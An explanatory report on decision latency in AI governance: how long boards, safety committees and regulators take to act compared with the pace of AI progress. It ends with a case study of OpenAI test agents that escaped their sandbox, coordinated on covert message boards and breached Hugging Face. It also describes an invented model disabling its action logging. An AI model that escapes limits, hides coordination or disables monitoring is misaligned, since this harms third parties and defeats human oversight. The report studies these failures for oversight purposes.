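# Decision latency in AI governance: boards, safety committees and regulators when AI progress is faster than they are

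## What is decision latency, and what makes it up?

Decision latency is the time from an event that calls for a decision to the moment the decision takes effect. The event might be a worrying test result at an AI company. The decision takes effect when someone has stopped training the model, held back the product or put a government order into force. The delay matters because the activity in question usually continues while people decide. It matters more in AI than in most fields because the systems improve from month to month and now do part of the research that improves them. If a board takes three months to decide a question about a model, the company may have replaced that model by then.

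The main companies involved are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program and carry out research tasks, whereas older systems did one fixed job.

### What there is to decide about

Most of the decisions concern a few stages of a model's development. A training run, which often takes weeks or months, repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it learns from data. In reinforcement learning, one kind of training, the model attempts tasks, software or people score the attempts, and the process strengthens behaviour that scored well. The model may run code and use tools during this training, so a safety problem can arise before there is a finished product to test.

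Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A release makes the model available to outsiders as an online service, which the company can switch off, or as a downloadable file, which it cannot recall.

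A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The rules are usually conditional. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

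On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The text, which appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as the old one, so a federal notice about "SI" may concern an ordinary chatbot. The order does not change earlier regulations or contracts. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department has since extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language. Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, and Tom's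 Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out the likely confusion.

### The five stages

Decision latency has five parts: detection, escalation, deliberation, order and execution. An invented case shows how they fit together.

A company is using reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks. One Monday morning, the model starts to switch off the software that records its actions during some of the tasks. An engineer notices the gap in the records that evening and tells her manager. By the next morning, the warning has reached the company's safety committee, which has the authority to stop the run. The committee asks for a second round of tests, waits for a legal opinion and for a member who is travelling, and decides twelve days later to stop. Someone then spends half a day working out which of several hundred running jobs the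 decision covers and writing the instruction. Saving the state of the run and shutting it down takes another half day.

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the event happens | someone recognises it as a problem | 12 hours |
| Escalation | someone recognises the problem | a person or body with authority to act has the warning | 12 hours |
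| Deliberation | the warning reaches that person or body | they decide | 12 days |
| Order | they decide | the people who must act have a valid instruction | 12 hours |
| Execution | the instruction arrives | the decision takes effect | 12 hours |

The total is 14 days, or 336 hours. If the company buys better monitoring and cuts detection from 12 hours to one, the total falls to 325 hours, a saving of about 3 per cent. Even if detection, escalation, order and execution all became instantaneous, the 12 days of deliberation would remain. Halving deliberation would save six days.

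In general, if a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the new total is (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) times the old one, so the saving can never exceed *f*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example, *f* is 1/28 for detection and 6/7 for deliberation. Spending money on alarms would therefore barely shorten the total here, though it might shorten it a lot in an organisation with a quick committee and poor monitoring. Telling these cases apart requires timing each stage separately.

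Detection is the hardest stage to time because it begins when the event occurs, before anyone has noticed it. A company that counts from the first alert will therefore understate its latency. The stage may also be getting longer. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

The observe-orient-decide-act loop, an older scheme from military writing, describes decision-making as a cycle that repeats as conditions change. It corresponds fairly well to detection, deliberation and execution, but it has no separate stage for escalation, which exists only because the person who sees the problem is often not the person authorized to act on it. The loop is still a useful reminder that real cases return to earlier stages. The committee in the example sent the matter back down for more tests,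 and after a run is stopped, someone has to decide when to restart it.

Some latency is useful because it allows time to gather evidence. The second round of tests, for example, might have shown that a faulty script, not the model, had switched off the records. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Waiting for an absent member, however, produces no evidence, and a figure for total latency does not separate the two kinds of delay.

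### Who decides what

The engineer in the example could probably have stopped the run herself within minutes if the company had let her. How long escalation takes depends on who holds which powers.

On-call staff, the engineers who watch running systems around the clock, can typically end a process, cut a network connection or withdraw the passwords an AI agent is using. Executives usually decide whether to end an expensive training run, postpone a release, or warn a customer or a government. An internal safety committee compares test results with the safety framework and judges whether the safeguards are good enough; its judgment is binding in some companies and advisory in others. The board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive and approves general policy. It meets on a fixed schedule, gets most of its information from the executives it oversees, and seldom rules on individual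 training runs.

Outside the company, a regulator applies existing law to particular cases. It may demand documents, investigate, impose penalties and, where the law allows, order a company to stop something. A legislature decides what the law allows. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this stays undisclosed. This makes problems harder for both regulators and legislatures to detect, and it means that escalation to a regulator begins inside the company.

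These bodies make different decisions, so it would be a mistake to compare their latencies directly. A legislature that takes two years to write a law is not failing to stop a training run that starts on Monday. Its delay has an effect later, when a regulator receives a warning but has no legal power to act on it.

### Where the idea comes from

Technology lawyers have worried about this mismatch for decades and call it the "pacing problem". Technologies develop faster and faster, while legislatures deadlock, agencies take longer to make rules and courts move no faster than before. Some activities end up under rules written for an earlier technology, and others under no rules. In an extreme case in 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up because they feared it could destroy the Earth.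 The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said that a ruling on the merits could take several years. The fear was groundless, but the case shows that one institution can have both a quick procedure for freezing a situation and a slow one for settling the question.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is the writer most closely associated with the pacing problem. There are broadly two ways to solve it, slowing the technology or speeding up the law. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant favours a version of the second for AI called soft law, which consists of codes, standards and commitments that set expectations but aren't directly enforceable by a government. He concedes that soft law is far from perfect but argues that it is better than the alternatives. Of the five stages, soft law can greatly shorten deliberation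 and order, because nobody has to pass a statute. Execution then depends on the company's willingness to comply, which is least certain when compliance is expensive.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related difficulty in 1980. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because a technology's effects become evident only as people build, deploy and scale it, and arrange their affairs around it.

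The Collingridge dilemma would remain even if every institution could decide instantly, because too little is known about a technology's effects early on. This limits what shorter latency can achieve, and it suggests also trying to make late decisions less harmful. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate error, and watch continually for mistakes while these could still be corrected. The harm from a late decision depends on how much of the damage is reversible, and a company can influence that before anything goes wrong. A committee's late decision does less harm if the company can still withdraw the model, as it can with an online service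 but not with a downloadable model.

In recent work, Bengio and colleagues apply these ideas directly to AI. They contrast capabilities that improve "significantly month-to-month" with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is the computing thresholds in several current rules, which place duties on a developer according to how much computing power it used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a finished model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold that counts only training may miss this gain, so a rule can become outdated even if every developer complies with it.

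*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay into three lags. The paper is about robots and their effects on work, not frontier models, but its method also applies here. Observational lag is the time until the effects of a deployment become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag from measurable harm to the arrival of support for the workers or regions affected. Observational lag corresponds to detection, and institutional lag to roughly the next three stages. Distributive lag resembles execution, because a measure counts only once it reaches the people it is for.

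Two of Liu's measurement rules are worth keeping. The first is that a response counts only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review or delivers material help, which excludes public statements and preliminary consultations. The second is that speed has to be read together with coverage, because an authority can respond promptly to every case it sees while seeing only a small share of all cases. Liu proposes these measures but reports no measured lags. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, likewise lists "governance latency" among the things to evaluate in large AI infrastructures, but presents the framework as conceptual and leaves the testing to others.

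### When AI systems are to do the alignment research

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. One influential plan is to leave much of this work to future AI systems. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team within a year. The plan is appealing because thousands of artificial researchers working without rest might solve the problem even if it is too hard for today's researchers in the time available.

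A system that can do alignment research can very probably do other AI research too, including research that makes models more capable. Under the plan, the hardest decisions therefore come when research is moving fastest. During those months, somebody has to decide whether to believe the safety results the AI systems produce, whether to let those systems train their successors, how to divide computing power between safety and capability, and whether an ambiguous sign of misbehaviour is reason enough to stop.

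Faster research makes latency a bigger problem in two ways. At five times the old pace, as much research happens in the 14 days of the invented example as used to happen in 70. Faster research also raises more questions, which lengthens the latency itself. Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of this effect. Suppose a committee can settle four questions a month on average, and both the arrival of questions and the length of discussions vary at random. The average time from arrival to decision, in months, is then 1 divided by the difference between the monthly capacity and the monthly arrivals. This is half a month with two questions a month, one month with three, and two months with three and a half. At four, the backlog grows without limit, even though the committee works as fast as before. A real committee would start to drop questions or approve them without proper review.

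How much this matters depends on whether AI progress accelerates. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030, and say that AI that speeds up AI research could cause the acceleration. Defenders of the plan can also reply that AI systems would help the deciders by spotting problems sooner and preparing the evidence better, which is plausible for detection and parts of deliberation. This works less well for the central question of whether the AI systems' own safety research is sound, because a committee that relies on the same systems to answer it is assuming they are trustworthy. People would have to check that research independently, at human speed.

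## How far does AI move while an institution decides?

How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. If a measure of capability doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during a delay of *L* days. Suppose a board meets every 90 days and a question comes up just after a meeting. If capability doubles every seven months, the best models will be about 1.35 times as capable, on that measure, when the board next meets. The factor is 1.7 if the doubling time is four months and 2 if it is 89 days.

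All three doubling times are estimates for the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50 per cent), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The four-month figure appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

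### How long institutions take

Company boards commonly meet about once a quarter. If a question is equally likely to arise on any day between two meetings 90 days apart, it waits 45 days on average. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.3. A chair can call an emergency meeting within hours, so only questions that nobody has marked as urgent have to wait for the next scheduled one. Committees can be just as slow on larger questions. When OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, it gave the committee 90 days to review the company's safety processes. OpenAI published the recommendations on 16 September, 111 days after the committee was set up.

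Legislation takes longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the draft, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Its duties for those models began to apply only in August 2025.

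California moved faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Wiener had introduced a broader bill in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state took almost 23 months if we count from that bill.

Outside testers need time as well. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to check whether the model cheated. Broader studies take months. METR worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic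 finished training two new models in roughly the same period, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

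| Delay | Length | Factor if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented case of the stopped training run | 14 days | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Gap between quarterly board meetings | 90 days | 1.35 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic's July models to METR's published review | 113 days | 1.45 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| California's SB 53, introduction to taking effect | 359 days | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |
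| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 48 | 860 | about 10,000 |

For the AI Act, only the seven-month column is a fair guide to what happened, because most of those 39 months fell before the faster doubling began. The other two figures in the row would apply to a law proposed today that took just as long. They are hard to take literally. A model whose horizon grew 860-fold from 16 hours could handle tasks that take a person almost seven working years, and nobody has tested a model on tasks that long.

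Small errors in the doubling time also matter more as the delay gets longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. If four months is wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, the 90-day factor lies between 1.6 and 1.8, which hardly matters, but the 39-month factor lies between about 470 and 1,800. The formula is therefore useful for delays of weeks or months and a poor forecast over years.

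### What the factor measures

A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its task horizon. Someone planning a cyberattack needs a model that can complete every step, so the horizon might grow for a year with little added danger, and then one small improvement might add a great deal. A company can also add safeguards while the horizon grows.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal gains in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. The tenfold increase from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from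 30 minutes to five hours.

METR estimates a model's horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, recording which ones the model completes, and fitting a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and security that a computer can mark. The human times come from people new to the problem, and METR cautions that an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

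The tests have also become too easy. Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

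AI models improve fastest at work that a computer can mark, such as coding, and this work makes up a large part of AI research. Designing a good safety test and weighing ambiguous results depend much more on judgment. If models continue to improve more slowly at work that needs judgment, AI will speed up the research that raises questions for a committee more than it speeds up the committee's answers.

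Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. For models without reasoning, the rise was 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress became 90 per cent faster from April 2024.

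The delay formula doesn't apply directly to index points, but they can be roughly converted into doublings of the task horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would then double about every 130 days. This only weakly confirms METR's trend, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

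Globaia's chart of Epoch's index shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. This newest score may be a one-off jump above the trend. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models, which can shift old scores by a few points.

The index also shows roughly how soon a decision about "the leading model" goes out of date. GPT-4 led for about a year, but since it lost first place in February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A board that meets quarterly would typically find that the lead had changed once or twice since its last meeting. But turnover partly reflects how close the competitors are, so two evenly matched companies could swap places every month while both improved slowly.

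### How much AI research AI systems now do

Anthropic has tried to measure how much its models are used for research, which capability scores don't show. It calls the measure an R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and outsiders can't easily check the figure because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The early growth rate can't last, because two more doublings would take the share past 100 per cent.

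OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated that November, reports success rates for AI agents on real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, the length of task the agents could complete at those fairly low success rates more than doubled in seven months.

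Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which could help with detection, but at only 35 per cent of tasks that involved launching them. Use of agents is growing faster than their success rate. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

Naam draws a much less dramatic conclusion from similar data. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives lengths 33 and 41 times as great, respectively. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests.

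The effect on the delay formula depends on which part of Naam's argument is right. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter but double just as quickly, they reach any given length about five doublings later, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, but the factor for a 90-day delay stays the same. Naam also argues that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. Slower growth would lower the factor. However, this claim rests on a few months of data from one company, and success rates on longer tasks rose considerably over a slightly longer period. Both findings can be true if agents are learning to complete long tasks occasionally before they can complete short ones reliably.

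For someone overseeing AI research, the reliability of AI's work and the effort of checking it matter as much as the share of work AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check results and by leaving detailed logs. It could also widen the gap, because people would have more experiments and code to review each day, and because those who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes. The paper proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many errors get past human reviewers.

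### Whether progress is accelerating

The delay formula assumes a fixed doubling time. If the doubling time shrinks during a delay, the total is the sum of the doublings in each period. Over six months, a steady four-month doubling time gives 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8. If the doubling time drops to two months halfway through, there are 2.25 doublings and the factor is 4.8.

The most direct evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

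The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR acknowledges that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain.

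Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

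The acceleration is also much harder to see from outside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace jumped once in 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. Including the unreleased models makes that much less plausible. A regulator who relies on public releases might therefore notice an acceleration months after the company's staff do.

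The exact speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold based on it. The company crosses the threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

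By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has. The measurement's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show which of them is right.

Cotra also estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Algorithmic research needs labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour at four to nine times at first and perhaps ten by now, because the easier discoveries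 are made first.

Anthropic employees estimate about 12 times, which is close to this. METR treats their estimate as very weak evidence because it comes from quick, informal polls. The result also depends heavily on the assumed weights. If Cotra is roughly right, a safety committee might face up to ten times as much research activity while capabilities advance only twice as fast, and its backlog could grow much faster than one would expect from the capability figures.

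In September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was then joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, described a more extreme possibility. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranges from several months to several years. Once AI systems do all the research, any improvement in them also makes them better at producing the next one. Christiano says the evidence is very uncertain but suggests that this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

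He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and stressed that these figures were subjective. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by thezvi, reports that by November he was predicting very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. The same post puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns readers against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

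Nine years of algorithmic progress in six months would be 18 times the old pace. At that speed, about four and a half years' worth of earlier progress would happen in the 90 days between two board meetings. The board would have to meet every five days to face no more change between meetings than it used to.

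## Where did the time go in the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and using tools without asking a person to approve each step. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, so the breach was a control incident, which is when an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to.

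Both companies later published dated accounts, which let us time the stages of the breach. OpenAI began to contain the agents about 55 days after one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. Detection and escalation took up most of that time, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a slow board or committee added to the delay.

### The warnings and the decisions

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, and switches off some safeguards so the results show the model's full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

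The first signs appeared in ordinary training, two months before the breach. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent working on a spreadsheet on 8 May tried to get files from the internet despite a block. On 12 May, another agent left a note in an internal service that supplies software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note, added their own, and began using the service as an unofficial message board.

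| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team saw this and some message-board activity | Nothing that it has described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the package service | Took the service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it |
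| 7 July | | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown AI agent | Asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Started to investigate |
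| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion | Began containment and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its role publicly |

The best chance to prevent the breach was probably on 27 June. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI writes only that they "advised" this, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped the run themselves. The agents, which had gained administrator access to the service the day before, kept it for another eight days, until the service crashed.

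Within a day of the crash, OpenAI had opened a security incident, taken the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July and restarted the tests a day later. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

### How the 55 days divide up

| Period | Days | Why the agents could continue | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 | A team had seen the behaviour, but no effective warning reached the people who could act | Escalation |
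| 27 June to 5 July | 8 | On-call staff had judged that the run could continue | Deliberation, ending in a decision not to stop |
| 5 to 8 July | 3 | OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests | Execution of an incomplete fix |
| 8 to 19 July | 11 | Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the new activity | Detection |
| 19 to 20 July | 1 | OpenAI was investigating and deciding what to shut down | Escalation to execution |

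Detection and escalation account for 43 of the 55 days, or 78 per cent. The starting date is approximate, because OpenAI says only that the team saw the activity "around the same time" as the events of 26 May. It is also unclear whether the team recognised the activity as a problem. If they didn't, the 32 days counted as escalation belong to detection, but the combined share is the same.

Faster deliberation after the alert of 19 July could have saved at most part of one day. OpenAI's report says that two senior bodies reviewed the investigation and the repairs that followed it: the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. None of the report's dated events shows a question waiting for either body. A technical report might leave out meetings, but there was little time for long deliberation between the alert and 20 July.

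The five stages don't describe the eight days after 27 June well. The alert, the investigation and the advice apparently all came on the same day, so a company that measured only how quickly staff close alerts would have recorded a success. But the answer was wrong, and nobody had a reason to revisit it until the service crashed. It would be misleading to describe the 23 days from alert to containment as slow decision-making.

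Stopping that run might not have been enough, either. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The model may already have learned the behaviour by late June. A stop in late May could have prevented some of that learning, but a stop on 27 June would have left OpenAI with a model likely to try again in the next test.

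### Eleven days without detection

The agents organised themselves much faster than OpenAI noticed them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 agent transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The first message on the main board was sent on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack began to wind down a week before OpenAI knew about it.

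Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI. Its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The last action came after the company's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about two and a half days after the agents first extracted secrets from its servers. Hugging Face used language models to separate important security signals from routine ones, SecurityBrief UK reports. It also had an easier problem, because an intruder in a live system is plainly unwelcome, whereas a hacking test is supposed to produce some hacking.

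Hugging Face also helped OpenAI to work out what had happened. The two companies had been in touch since 17 July, but OpenAI had made contact because it thought it might be a victim. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which is how OpenAI discovered its own part in it (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

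Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters (a group of linked computers) and could read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A longer delay might therefore have made detection harder.

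Initial containment took about a day after the alert, and in the first hours of 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. All work with the research model's family had reportedly stopped by 23 July, but OpenAI dates the end of training and use of the model itself to 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version that was still running. The published dates don't show how much of this time OpenAI spent deciding to shut the models down and how much it spent finding them all.

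Even a one-day response would have been too slow at the height of the attack. On 11 July, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours they had high-level access to several of the company's clusters. Even if OpenAI had noticed that first command and responded as fast as it did on 19 and 20 July, it would have acted after the worst of the escalation. To prevent that escalation, OpenAI would have had to notice something in the three days between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in.

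### Why the warnings did not reach the right people

OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident. Yet both the team in late May and the responders on 27 June had seen message-board activity. At least two groups of staff therefore knew something that the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not know or did not understand.

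Part of the delay came from how OpenAI classified problems. The company concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI responded as a security team would to an intruder, by fixing the flaw and removing access. An alignment team would have asked why separate agents were cooperating to get around their limits, and whether they would do so again. The fix wiped the old message board as a side effect but left the model unchanged.

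The setting probably made matters worse, because staff can easily mistake a real escape for good performance in a test where models are supposed to attack software. All three monitoring alerts also came on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). OpenAI hasn't said whether this affected the decisions, but senior staff and specialists from other teams are usually harder to reach then.

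There was also too much data for people to read. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the results (The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Even Wijk and colleagues, who investigated afterwards and knew what to look for, had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

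OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents, not research tests. The company claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have cut the time to detection from 11 days to little more than two. The claim is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that their actions were probably unauthorised. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and an alert would still have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. OpenAI has since said that it will clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

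### How far outsiders can check the account

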